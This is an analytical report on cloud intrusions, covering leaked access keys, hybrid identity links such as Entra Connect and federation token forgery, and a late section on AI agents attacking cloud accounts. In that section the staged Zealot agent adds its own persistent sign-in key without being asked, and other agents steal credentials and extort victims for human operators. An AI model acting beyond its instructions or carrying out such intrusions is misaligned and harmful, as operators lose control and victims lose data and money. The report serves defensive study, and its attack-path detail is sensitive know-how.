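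Clutch released a free tool that disables a key as soon as AWS flags it. Even that may be too late, because an intruder can use the key to obtain a temporary sign-in that still works after the key is disabled. Datadog has seen attackers stay in accounts this way. The owner therefore also has to look for other access the intruder has created.

### Replacing keys with credentials that expire

Most programs on cloud machines can use a role or its equivalent instead of a stored key, and staff can sign in through their employer's directory. Both methods provide temporary credentials, which also help after a breach. Investigators can use each credential to identify the machine or task that made a request, and they have fewer hours of logs to search because it expires quickly.

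Build pipelines, which automatically test and install new code, are harder to move off stored keys because they often run outside the company's cloud account. Their work also means they usually have broad permissions. With keyless sign-in, the pipeline service gives each run a signed statement of its identity. The cloud provider checks the signature and whether the customer has agreed to trust that pipeline, then issues credentials that soon expire, so nobody has to store a cloud key in the pipeline. The customer still has to write the trust rule carefully, because a rule that admits too many pipelines repeats the mistake in Brindle's payroll role.

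Datadog's 2026 study shows how organizations that use GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, sign in to each provider:

| | Only keyless | Keyless and long-lived keys | Only long-lived keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

On AWS, the share of organizations that use only keyless sign-in has grown from 37% in 2024. On Azure, 57% of organizations use keyless sign-in somewhere, but 95% still use long-lived keys, either alongside it or instead of it. An organization that moves nine of its ten pipelines to keyless sign-in has fewer keys to leak, but an intruder may still get in with a key from the tenth.

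The second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm shows how much expiry can help. Wiz found up to 400,000 different secrets in one set of the worm's files and could verify roughly 10,000. More than half of those were short-lived tokens, and only 25 such tokens still worked on 1 December, a week after the attack began, while over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked. Expiry doesn't stop an intruder who acts at once, though, and Datadog warns that the worm also looks for temporary credentials in the metadata service.

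Companies are removing old keys from their pipelines but creating new ones for AI services. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share of organizations using AI models hosted by their cloud provider rose from 13% to 21% on AWS, from 17% to 23% on Google Cloud and from 11% to 16% on Azure. Nearly half of the organizations that use Google's Gemini models have long-lived keys for them, compared with 17% of those that use Amazon Bedrock, the AWS equivalent.

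Azure's AI service creates long-lived keys by default, and 97% of organizations leave that setting unchanged. Their keys are available for someone to copy, whether or not the organization uses them. Thieves want AI keys because they can resell access to the models while the owner pays the bill. GitGuardian found 1.3 million leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Most programs that use AI keys could use a role or its equivalent instead, as they would for any other cloud service.

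### Restricting where a key works

Data perimeters can make a stolen key less useful even before the owner discovers the theft. Tafani-Dereeper describes several ways to build one on AWS. A company can make a bucket readable only from its own network, restrict a role's credentials to the network where its machine runs, or stop its machines from copying data to buckets outside the company.

Each rule has gaps. If Brindle protects only its payroll bucket, a thief with a powerful key can't read the salary files from home but may still be able to create expensive machines. Most data perimeters seem to be this limited. Datadog found that 47% of organizations put them in individual bucket policies, while few use organization-wide limits. Organization-wide limits can't protect the management account, and Truffle Security found 130 working root keys for management accounts among the leaked keys it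 tested.

Companies can also set organization-wide limits that stop staff from creating new IAM users or access keys, and Google Cloud has a similar setting for service account keys. Existing keys stay in place, so the company still has to find and retire them.

Brindle could restrict the contractor's key to its office network while checking whether any program still needs the key. A thief then couldn't use the key from elsewhere, but an intruder on an office laptop still could.

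## How can an intruder cross between an office directory and the cloud?

The intruder who took over Brindle Freight's domain controller could get into staff email through the server that copies accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID. If Brindle let staff sign in to AWS through the same directory, the intruder could reach AWS too.

### Three ways to share a sign-in

Microsoft offers three ways to check the password of someone with an account in both directories. One, password hash synchronization, copies a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, from Active Directory to Entra ID every two minutes. Entra ID can then check passwords itself, even if the office is offline.

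Pass-through authentication checks passwords for cloud sign-ins against the office directory. When someone signs in to their email, a small program on an office server, called an agent, checks the password with a domain controller and returns the result to Entra ID.

With federation, Entra ID sends the user to a separate sign-in server, which the organization often runs itself. That server checks the password and issues a sign-in token, a signed statement of who the user is. Entra ID accepts the token if the signature matches the organization's key.

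The server that copies accounts runs a Microsoft program called Entra Connect, and it is a valuable target whichever method a company uses. According to Microsoft's *Storm-0501*, a 2024 report on a criminal group, the installer creates one account for the server in each directory. The account in the office directory can change users' passwords and copy data from the domain controllers. An intruder with the cloud account may be able to set the cloud password of any synchronized user. The server stores both accounts' passwords encrypted, but an intruder who controls it may be able to decrypt them.

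An intruder who already controls Active Directory can reset an employee's office password instead of using those accounts. With hash synchronization, the new password works in the cloud a few minutes later. The employee's Entra roles determine what the intruder can do next. An Entra role, unlike an AWS role, is a set of permissions, and the most powerful is Global Administrator.

With pass-through authentication, Entra ID relies on an agent on the office network to check passwords. An intruder who controls the agent could make it accept a wrong password, or record the right ones as people sign in.

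Stealing a federation key gives an intruder the most access, because they can then use their own computer to create valid tokens for any user. Weinert (2020), in *Understanding "Solorigate"'s Identity IOCs*, compares a token to a theater ticket and its signature to the hologram on the ticket, so someone who can print the hologram can make tickets without going to the box office.

Multi-factor sign-in, which requires something besides a password, such as a phone, also protects less under federation. With the other two methods, the second check normally happens in the cloud, so an intruder who controls only the password cannot sign in. A federation token can include a claim that the user has already passed a second check, and a forger can add that claim. Customers can set Entra ID to do its own check regardless of that claim.

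Hash synchronization has a smaller weakness in how it handles expired accounts. According to Microsoft's comparison of the methods, it copies an account's disabled status to the cloud within 30 minutes but does not copy its expired status. If Brindle sets a contractor's office account to expire when the contract ends, the contractor may still be able to read Brindle's email until someone disables the account.

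Microsoft nevertheless recommends hash synchronization to everyone, including companies that mainly use another method. Among the ransomware victims it has helped, those with hashes already in the cloud could sign in again within hours, while others took weeks to restore their office systems. Microsoft doesn't say how many victims it compared, but the reasoning is sound, because the other two methods stop working when the office servers do.

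Some companies build their own links. Microsoft's incident response team investigated a break-in at an organization that used a custom program to copy users between business systems. The program ran on a server that was open to the internet and had no multi-factor sign-in. The intruder found credentials there for an account with Global Administrator-level permissions.

### From the cloud to the office

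An intruder who starts in the cloud can also reach office computers. Many companies manage their laptops with Intune, a Microsoft cloud service. The incident response team lists Intune Administrator as a dangerous Entra role because its holder can install software on the company's devices or wipe them. If Brindle used Intune, an intruder with this role could install a program on the technician's laptop without sending a malicious attachment, then move through the office network as the first intruder did.

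A feature called password writeback copies passwords reset in Entra ID to the office's Active Directory, so an intruder who resets an employee's cloud password may also get their office account. The incident response team describes an intruder who persuaded a help desk worker to change a Global Administrator's multi-factor authentication details, then used the self-service page to reset that administrator's password. The team doesn't say whether writeback was on.

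Companies can also copy groups from Entra ID to Active Directory and use them to control who can open on-premises applications. Microsoft's documentation suggests this and advises companies to treat the owners of groups that control access as privileged users, according to Entra Diff, a website that tracks changes to the documentation (*Protect M365 From On Premises Attacks*, 2026).

Microsoft recommends managing devices from the cloud so that an intruder in the office can't use the office's own management tools against cloud administrators. But a cloud intruder can then reach every laptop that the company moves to Intune, so the move is probably worthwhile only if the cloud administrators have strong multi-factor sign-in.

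| Link | Direction | What the receiving side trusts | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password hash synchronization | Office to cloud | Password changes from Active Directory | Give synchronized accounts no administrator roles |
| Pass-through authentication | Office to cloud | The agent's answer about a password | Guard the agent's server like a domain controller |
| Federation | Office to cloud | Any token signed with the organization's key | Move to cloud sign-in, or keep the key in special hardware |
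| Exchange hybrid | Office to cloud | The office mail server's cloud identity | Use a separate identity and remove old credentials |
| Intune | Cloud to office | Instructions from device administrators | Grant the role only when someone needs it |
| Password writeback | Cloud to office | Passwords reset in the cloud | Require multi-factor sign-in before a reset |
| Groups copied to Active Directory | Cloud to office | Group membership set in the cloud | Protect group owners like administrators |

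### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds intrusions

In 2020, intruders used malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing networks, to enter US government agencies and private companies. The US government attributes the intrusions to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*. CISA was also investigating cases where the same intruders may have guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator credentials instead.

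Weinert, who worked at Microsoft at the time, describes the usual sequence. Orion typically runs with high privileges, so the intruders could gain administrator access on the office network and steal the federation server's signing key. They forged tokens for privileged cloud users, then used those users' permissions to add their own credentials to existing applications, generally ones that already had permission to read email. They could then read email as the application without forging more tokens. A company that replaced only its signing key would have left those credentials working.

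In some organizations, the intruders also changed Entra ID's settings so that it trusted their own federation server. They gave it a name similar to the real server's, so if the real name ended in "01", theirs might have the letter O in place of the zero.

Forged tokens are hard to detect because their signatures are genuine. Microsoft noticed some because the forgers had been careless. Some tokens were valid for exactly 40 hours, which is unusually long, and others arrived before their stated time of issue. Microsoft generally kept the relevant logs for only about 30 days, and CISA warned that most ordinary logs would no longer show activity more than 90 days old. Any count of the organizations where intruders forged tokens would therefore be too low.

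The malicious code in Orion was a failure in a supplier's product, and no setting in Entra ID would have removed it. Weinert wrote that Microsoft knew of no flaw in its own software that had exposed the signing keys. Microsoft had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because federation is supposed to accept every correctly signed token.

How far the intruders got depended on the choices of the customers, who had given Orion broad access to their networks and, in some cases, had administrator accounts without multi-factor sign-in. A company can also keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens without releasing the key. Weinert suggests these devices may be one reason the intruders sometimes added a trusted server of their own instead of stealing a key.

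### Storm-0501

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts money. In attacks Microsoft reported in 2024, the group got in through known flaws in unpatched servers or with credentials that other criminals had probably stolen. It then collected passwords from one machine after another until it took over the domain controllers.

The group crossed to the cloud in two ways. It found the Entra Connect servers and extracted the passwords of their synchronization accounts. In other cases, it controlled the office account of a domain administrator who was also a Global Administrator in Entra ID, with multi-factor sign-in turned off. Microsoft notes that the second way works if the person uses the same password for both accounts or has saved the cloud password in an office browser.

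Once the group had a Global Administrator's account, it made Entra ID trust a federated domain it controlled, much as the SolarWinds intruders had done. It could then sign in as almost any user. In some cases it later encrypted the victim's office computers for ransom, and in others it only kept its access.

By 2025 the group had moved the extortion itself to the cloud. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a large company whose subsidiaries had separate Active Directory domains and separate cloud directories. The report begins after the group gained administrator control of one domain. The group used the Entra Connect server's cloud account to study users and permissions, then tried to sign in as several privileged users, but multi-factor sign-in and other access rules stopped every attempt.

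The group moved to another subsidiary's domain, took over a second Entra Connect server and studied the cloud directory connected to it. It found a synchronized Global Administrator account that belonged to a program and had no second factor registered. The group reset the account's password in Active Directory, and hash synchronization copied the new password to the cloud. When the group signed in, Entra ID prompted it to register a second factor, and it registered its own.

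Another rule required anyone administering Azure to use a computer registered in both directories. The group tried several office machines without success before it found a server that qualified.

As Global Administrator, the group could give itself control of all the company's Azure resources. It opened private storage to the internet, copied the storage access keys and downloaded the data. Intruders usually get in through public storage or stolen keys, but this group exposed the storage and took the keys after it already had control. A check of the cloud security settings the day before would have shown the storage as private.

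The group then deleted storage and backups on a large scale. Azure blocked some of the deletions because the company had locked resources or made their contents unchangeable. The group removed several of these protections and kept deleting. It encrypted the remaining data with its own key and then deleted the key, but this failed because Azure lets customers recover deleted keys for 90 days by default. The group sent its ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from a compromised user's account.

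In 2024, the group entered office networks through product flaws that the networks' owners could have patched. The crossings in both years depended mainly on settings. In each case, a Global Administrator account lacked multi-factor sign-in, and in 2025 that account was also synchronized from the office directory. The company attacked in 2025 had also left at least one Entra Connect server without Microsoft's security software. Microsoft is partly responsible because it designed the synchronization accounts and set their permissions.

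Microsoft's two reports seem to disagree about whether synchronization copies cloud administrators' passwords. In 2024 Microsoft wrote that it doesn't, but a year later it described a case in which a Global Administrator's password was copied. Perhaps the account was already synchronized when someone made it an administrator. Either way, a company can't safely assume that its administrators' passwords won't be copied.

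### The Exchange hybrid flaw

Exchange is Microsoft's mail server software. A company that keeps some mailboxes in the office and others in the cloud can connect the two, which Microsoft calls a hybrid deployment. Until 2025, the office server and the cloud mail service shared an identity in Entra ID. An intruder with administrator access to the office server could exploit this to gain significant control of the company's cloud email.

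The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-53786. CISA published *Microsoft Releases Guidance on High-Severity Vulnerability (CVE-2025-53786) in Hybrid Exchange Deployments* (2025) on 6 August. The next day, CISA's *ED 25-02* ordered federal agencies to deal with the flaw by the following Monday morning. Neither Microsoft nor CISA knew of any attacks using it at the time. CISA acted quickly because an intruder who already controlled the office server could cross so easily from there into the cloud.

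Installing the April 2025 update doesn't fix the problem by itself. The update lets the office server use a separate cloud identity, but the customer still has to set up that identity and remove the old credentials from the shared one. CISA required even agencies that had stopped using the hybrid arrangement to remove them. Like the contractor's access key at Brindle, these credentials can keep working long after anyone needs them.

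The shared identity was a product flaw, because customers could not choose a separate one before April 2025. After that, leaving the old credentials in place became a misconfiguration. A scan that checks only software versions would miss it, because a fully updated server can still be linked to the cloud through the old credentials.

### How common are these links?

The evidence here is much weaker than for buckets or access keys. Microsoft's and CISA's accounts of these attacks give no figure for how many organizations run hybrid identity or how many cloud administrators are synchronized from an office. The available statements are impressions and case reports:

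| Question | Best available statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How many organizations have an office directory to connect? | Most customers, in 2020 (Weinert) | General statement, no figure |
| Which sign-in method is most common? | Password hash synchronization (Microsoft, 2025) | General statement, no figure |
| Are cloud administrators synchronized from the office? | Microsoft's investigators have seen it | Break-ins they investigated |
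| Do these accounts lack multi-factor sign-in? | Intruders commonly target service accounts that do | Break-ins they investigated |

Microsoft's incident response team works with hundreds of customers a year, so it has seen many such systems. But companies often call the team because they have lost control of Entra ID, so dangerous settings are probably more common among its customers than elsewhere. A consultant writing in Practical 365's *Focus on Security During Cloud Transition*, however, rarely saw highly privileged roles assigned to people's everyday accounts. Among Microsoft's recommendations for this problem, his clients were best at following the one to separate administrators' accounts. Both observations can be true, because a company can give its administrators separate accounts and still synchronize those accounts from the office directory.

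Microsoft could probably count how many organizations have an account like the one Storm-0501 used in 2025. Entra ID records whether each account is synchronized and which roles it has, and Microsoft could combine this with records of multi-factor registration. Any customer can look up the synchronization and roles of its own accounts.

An average across all accounts would be less useful, because an intruder needs only one account. A group of companies with many directories, like the 2025 victim, could have good rules in almost all of them and still be vulnerable.

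### What Microsoft has changed

In August 2024 Microsoft reduced what an intruder can do with a synchronization account by removing permissions that the account's role didn't use, according to Tenable's *Despite recent security hardening Entra ID synchronization feature remains open for abuse*. Tenable sells a product that monitors these systems, so it has a reason to stress the remaining danger. But Microsoft probably can't remove the danger completely, because synchronization has to be able to change accounts.

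A version of Entra Connect from May 2025 lets the server sign in to the cloud as an application. Microsoft also advises customers to turn on the server's security chip, which can protect the stored credentials from the kind of extraction Storm-0501 used. According to Entra Diff's *Hardening update to Microsoft Entra Connect Sync* (2026), Microsoft later moved synchronization to a dedicated application in Entra ID and told customers to upgrade by 30 September 2026 or risk disruption. Many customers should replace old versions by the deadline, but an intruder who controls an upgraded server may still be able to use its connection to the cloud.

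The largest change in 2026 concerns hard matching. When Active Directory sends a new user to the cloud, Entra ID looks for an existing cloud account with the same identifier. If it finds one, Active Directory takes control of that account. Companies need this to connect accounts they created separately, but an intruder who could edit users in Active Directory might use it to take over a cloud administrator's account. Tomer Nahum, of the security company Semperis, calls this SyncJacking. Microsoft confirmed it as a vulnerability, so the risk comes partly from a flaw in the product as well as from who can edit the office directory.

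Microsoft (2026) announced that from 1 June it would block hard matches to cloud users who hold Entra roles. Entra Diff's *Whats New Archive* (2026) lists a second restriction, due from 1 July, that stops Entra Connect from changing which office user an account belongs to once Entra ID has recorded the connection. Nahum had expected Microsoft to start blocking such changes in March.

Entra Diff's *Configure Microsoft Entra Connect for an existing tenant* (2026) shows that the July documentation also covered users who are eligible for a privileged role but haven't activated it. Microsoft enforces these checks in the cloud, so they protect even customers running old versions of the software.

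An intruder can still cross in several ways. The June change doesn't affect users without Entra roles, nor does it affect soft matching, which pairs accounts by email address. According to the July documentation, cloud-managed accounts with writeback enabled are exempt. The June announcement mentions only Entra roles, but permissions over Azure resources come from a separate set of roles. The change may therefore not protect a developer who controls a company's Azure storage but holds no Entra role.

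None of these changes prevents an intruder from using a stolen federation key, because Entra ID still has to accept tokens signed by the customer's server. They also don't affect existing synchronization. In the 2025 attack, the administrator's account was already synchronized, so Storm-0501 didn't need to match a new user to it. The group changed the account's password through the same process that handles employees' ordinary password changes.

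For that case, Microsoft advises creating administrator accounts only in the cloud, registering a second factor for each in advance, and removing administrator roles from every synchronized account. If Brindle did this, an intruder who controlled its domain controller could still reset staff passwords and read the email of anyone without a second factor. But resetting the administrator's office password would no longer give the intruder control of Entra ID.

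## What have AI attackers done in cloud environments?

People carried out the Storm-0501 attacks step by step, and the Shai-Hulud worm repeated a prewritten routine. An AI agent, unlike the worm, can choose a new step when something unexpected happens. Since late 2025, security companies have reported real break-ins to cloud accounts in which agents, or people working closely with language models, did much of the work. Researchers have also staged such attacks.

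Researchers who stage an attack can see which steps the agents took without help, but they choose which weaknesses to include. Real break-ins exploit weaknesses the victim already had, but investigators have to work out from logs and leftover files which steps a person took and which a model took.

### A staged attack on Google Cloud

In April 2026, Unit 42 published a test of Zealot, a system it had built to see whether language models could attack a cloud environment by themselves. The AI company Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that AI did 80–90% of the work in a state-sponsored spying campaign, but Unit 42 thought there was still little evidence about AI attacks on the cloud.

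Zealot has a supervisor agent and three specialist agents. One specialist maps networks, another attacks web applications, and the third uses stolen credentials to explore permissions and data. The supervisor records everything they find, chooses which specialist acts next and gives it an instruction. Unit 42 chose this design because agents without central control repeated each other's work or took conflicting actions.

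The researchers started Zealot on a virtual machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment where they had planted weaknesses. They told it to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's service for analyzing large data sets, and left it to work out how.

| Stage | What the agents did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Found a second network and a machine there that ran a web application | A connection between the two networks |
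| Entry | Used a flaw in the application to get the machine's credentials from the metadata service | A planted web flaw |
| Exploration | Listed the available data sets, chose one labeled "production" and tried to open it, but Google Cloud refused | A service account that could see what data existed |
| Theft | Exported the data to a new bucket, gave the service account a role that could read the bucket, and copied the data | A service account that could export data and grant itself a storage role |

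The web flaw was the same type that Datadog describes in the Capital One breach. The last stage was the most direct kind of privilege escalation.

The most informative part of the test is that Zealot found another way to the same data after being refused. A fixed script would have stopped there unless its author had prepared for that refusal. Unit 42 also describes Zealot getting stuck with a service account that had few permissions. The supervisor sent the network specialist back to look further, and the agents found a second application whose service account could do much more.

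After taking over a machine, Zealot also added its own sign-in key so that it could return later, which nobody had asked it to do. Unit 42 interprets this as a sign of "emergent intelligence". A simpler explanation is that public descriptions of attacks often include this step, so a model could have learned it from them. Either way, an operator can't assume that an agent will do only what it was told.

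The researchers planted the weaknesses in this test, so Zealot's success doesn't show how often it would find a path through a real account. Unit 42 writes that such weaknesses exist in most cloud environments, which may well be true of large organizations because they have many machines. But an intruder usually starts from one machine, and Datadog's 2024 figures suggest that most machines don't have such dangerous permissions.

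The agents also needed human help. The network specialist often focused on an internet address that a human could see was irrelevant, and the agents sometimes repeated the same steps until someone intervened. Unit 42 concludes that the models needed "minimal human guidance", but it doesn't count the interventions. It also doesn't name the models, so nobody can repeat the test with the same models or tell how much a newer one would improve the result.

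Unit 42 gives no success rate over repeated runs either. A system that succeeds in only 10% of runs has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a team could report that one success. Criminals can also keep trying, so a system with a low success rate can still be dangerous, but each failure gives the victim another chance to notice the attack.

### From an open bucket to administrator in eight minutes

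On 28 November 2025, an intruder stole working access keys from public S3 buckets and, eight minutes later, controlled an administrator's role in the owner's AWS account. Brucato and Clark (2026) describe the intrusion in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, written for the security company Sysdig.

The buckets held data for the victim's AI models. They had names typical of AI tools, and the intruder was searching for such names. The keys belonged to a user that could read settings across much of the account and change the code of AWS functions. The intruder first tried to take on roles with names like "sysadmin", but AWS denied the requests. The intruder then rewrote an existing function that had an administrator's role and used it to create an access key for an administrator.

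This path needed a public bucket, a long-lived key inside it, a user that could rewrite functions, and a function with an administrator's role. The owner could have blocked it by fixing any one of these, although the intruder might then have found another path.

The intruder used 11 distinct identities, made up of five users and six roles. Brucato and Clark put the number at 19 because they count the five users plus each of the 14 temporary sessions in which the intruder took on a role, which makes the break-in sound wider than it was. One user's name suggested that it connected the account to Azure, so the intruder may have been close to a second cloud.

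With administrator access, the intruder collected stored secrets, logs and files. They also read the results of an AWS tool that finds unused permissions and resources open to outsiders, which the victim could have used to fix its account. The intruder then ran nine AI models at the victim's expense and rented a powerful machine that costs $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes for no clear reason.

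### Two cases of extortion

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a real ransomware attack in which AI agents did most of the technical work in less than ten hours. The attacker entered through a publicly reachable interface. Agents mapped the company's internal services and searched its code for passwords and tokens. One token gave access to the system where the company kept its secrets, including administrator credentials. The attacker then took over a build pipeline and used it to steal cloud access keys.

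The attacker used those keys to run the victim's own AI models, so the victim paid for part of the attack. An agent also wrote an 80-page report on the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses it had exploited.

According to Unit 42, a person set the objectives and made the important decisions, though its account also says the agents breached the network "autonomously". The agents still did a large share of the work, carrying out the steps, sharing what they found and changing their plans when something failed.

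A second case took place almost entirely in AWS. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an investigation by the Israeli security company Sygnia. A lone attacker exploited weaknesses in a web application to get an access key, then did enough damage within 72 hours to demand money.

The attacker used AI to do four things at the same time: search for more credentials, create ways to get back in, copy databases, and disrupt the victim's services to show what they could do. Many of the secrets were easy to take because the victim had stored them as plain text in buckets. Sygnia also blames gaps in monitoring and in how the victim managed identities and permissions.

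### Agents that steal keys

A cloud account can also serve as a base for attacks on other people. In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure and set up a group of AI agents there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The intruder used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prewritten instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. They fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the organization's own addresses.

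Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the case in September 2026. CyberInsider reports that Google drew on Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of attackers and activity that its platforms detected. The case is strong evidence that agents can run a large credential theft once they have an environment to run in, but much weaker evidence that they can break into a cloud account, because the intruder had done that before the agents started.

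Amazon reported another campaign in November. The attackers used ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents test systems for weaknesses. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, stole the API keys stored in them and checked that the keys worked. The attackers then used those keys to pay for the models the agents ran on in the next thefts.

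People still directed the campaign, telling the agents which countries to target and in what order, to prefer companies' live websites to personal projects, and to skip targets in mainland China. The agents got in through default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed settings files and known software flaws, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The agents also tried to reach cloud metadata services through web flaws, as Zealot had done.

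Amazon learned this because the agents contacted its decoy servers and sent their working records along with their requests. The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon couldn't confirm every result in them. An agent that mistakes an invalid key for a working one would record a success, so the number of real thefts could be much lower than the number recorded.

TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes campaigns in which attackers used AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX, with web-server break-ins and stolen credentials to map AWS accounts and reach sensitive resources. AWS refused some of their requests, but they still reached secrets that live systems were using, according to eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026). On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies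 on recovering from intrusions that use such tools.

Attacks by AI agents also fail. Perplexity, an AI search company, reported in December that an agent tool called Cairn had attacked it for two weeks in search of credentials for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's AI model service. *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent sent 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, about 60 a second, and got nothing. Perplexity has an interest in saying that the attack failed, but it also found evidence that the same attacker had broken into two other companies. Failures like this one are probably more common than the published cases suggest, because companies have little reason to investigate attacks they blocked, and even less to publish the results.

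### How do investigators know that an AI was involved?

A fast attack isn't necessarily an AI attack, though investigators often cite speed as a sign of AI. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intruder who used eight stolen AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days in autumn 2026. At one point, the intruder sent 56 requests in 141 milliseconds to read the startup scripts of 56 machines, where developers sometimes leave passwords.

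The requests were sent at a rate of one every 2.5 milliseconds, far too fast for a language model to have considered each reply before sending the next request. An ordinary program must have sent them in bulk. A model may have written that program or decided when to run it, but we can't tell from the speed.

Elastic's better evidence is that the server behind the attack was running CyberStrikeAI, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools. But Cybersecurity360's *Intrusione CyberStrikeAI su AWS* reports that Elastic couldn't prove that a model made the decisions and doesn't know how the intruder got the credentials.

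In the eight-minute case, Brucato and Clark infer the use of AI from the intruder's code and mistakes. The code had thorough error handling and explanatory comments, and the intruder seemed to have written it very quickly. One script referred to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist. The intruder also tried to enter AWS accounts using made-up account IDs, including one whose digits counted upward. One session was named "claude-session".

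The clues together make it likely that a language model wrote at least some of the code, although a careless person copying examples from a manual might also try a made-up account number. The clues don't show whether an agent ran the attack or a person asked a chatbot for one script after another. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* states as fact that the attacker deployed language models within seconds of getting the keys, which the evidence doesn't establish.

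Unit 42 had better evidence of AI use in the ransomware case. It found calls to several AI models at once and files that agents had used to pass information to each other. The attacker also claimed during negotiations to have used AI, but extortionists have a reason to exaggerate their abilities.

| Case | Way in | Weakness used | Human role | Time | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
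| Zealot (staged) | Started on a machine inside | Planted web flaw, service account that could grant itself a role | Set the goal, broke loops | Not published | Unit 42, which built it |
| AWS administrator takeover | Access key in a public bucket | Function with an administrator's role | Unclear | 8 minutes to administrator | Sysdig |
| Ransomware attack | Public interface | Passwords and tokens in code | Set goals, made main decisions | Under 10 hours | Unit 42, partly from the attacker's claims |
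| AWS extortion | Access key taken through a web application | Plain-text secrets, broad permissions | Lone attacker using AI | 72 hours | Sygnia |
| Credential harvest | Earlier cloud break-in | Vulnerable systems found by scanning | Broke in, supplied the instructions | Under 6 hours | Google and Mandiant |
| CyberStrikeAI | Stolen credentials, source unknown | Startup scripts that may contain secrets | Unclear | 16 days, including a 14-day pause | Elastic Security Labs |
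| ARTEX key theft | Exposed AI applications | Default passwords, exposed files, known flaws | Chose targets and limits | About a month | Amazon, from the agents' records |
| Perplexity | Disposable accounts | None, as every attempt failed | Set the goal | Two weeks | Perplexity, the target |

Almost everyone in the last column sells security or cloud services, and attacks by AI attract more attention than ordinary ones, so they have a reason to see AI where the evidence is weak. They can also miss AI, because they recognize it mainly from traces that attackers leave behind. An attacker who deletes the AI agents' files might look like a fast and skilled human.

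### Do programmable interfaces favor AI agents?

Unit 42 argues that cloud environments suit AI agents especially well because "every action has a programmatic equivalent". Language models read and write text, and the control plane accepts structured text requests and returns structured replies that often explain why a request failed. Cloud providers also publish detailed manuals, which models have probably learned from.

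An agent can also query the control plane for the resources in the account and the permissions of its current identity. It can work through hundreds of roles and may find a combination of permissions that a human reviewer missed. When it has valid credentials, its requests look like those of the identity it has taken over.

The Zealot test offers some support. In Unit 42's example of an agent getting stuck, the network specialist was scanning addresses much as an intruder would in an office. The cloud specialist was refused twice and got past both refusals by sending different requests to the control plane. Immediate refusals also help an attacker who often guesses wrong. In the eight-minute case, the made-up account numbers barely slowed the intruder, because AWS refused the requests and the intruder went on to the next idea.

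But most of these advantages also help ordinary programs. Pacu and TAC search for escalation paths without a language model, and in 2018 strangers were already trying leaked AWS keys within half an hour. AI adds a smaller advantage, which is that an agent can read an unfamiliar reply and think of something else to try, as Zealot did when it couldn't open the data set.

Programs can work in office networks too. An intruder can operate most office servers through text commands, and an ordinary employee's account can usually look up a lot in Active Directory. The ransomware agents in Unit 42's real case moved through internal services, code and a secrets system before they had any cloud keys.

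The control plane also keeps logs that can help the defender, since an agent that tries hundreds of requests leaves hundreds of entries. The CyberStrikeAI intruder set off 78 alerts, 65 on the first day. But all were of low or medium severity, and they made sense only when grouped by source address. The intruder then did nothing visible for two weeks before returning. Elastic concluded that the pause did more harm than the burst of requests, because monitoring tools usually look for connected events within a much shorter period.

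A proper test of Unit 42's argument would run the same agents many times on an office network and a cloud account of similar difficulty, then compare the results. Neither Zealot nor any of the real cases does this, so they show that agents can use cloud interfaces well, but not that they do better there than on an office network. Benchmark scores on cloud tasks can't settle the question either unless they are compared with scores on equally hard office tasks.

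### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

Many investigators stress that the attackers used no new techniques. The attacker Sygnia investigated used established techniques and no unknown software flaws, and Unit 42 says the same of the ransomware attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent that could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, and found no new technique in them. Symantec's decoy didn't run the agent's tools, so the case shows what the agent was told to do but not whether it could do it.

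Familiar protections still work. In the ransomware attack, the agents tried to hide a backdoor in the files that define the company's cloud setup, but the company's strict controls on changes to those files stopped them. In a separate case, Columbus Post reports that the internet services company Cloudflare investigated the theft of a token from a build pipeline. The thief sent about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour. The token worked from any address and had no limit on the number of requests. Restricting either could have stopped or slowed the thief.

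How much faster the agents were than people is uncertain. Unit 42 estimates that the ten-hour ransomware attack would normally have taken people about two weeks. If that means 14 full days, the agents were about 34 times as fast, but if it means ten eight-hour working days, they were eight times as fast. Sygnia says the 72-hour attack it reported would otherwise have taken weeks. Both are experts' estimates, since nobody had a human team attack the same company for comparison.

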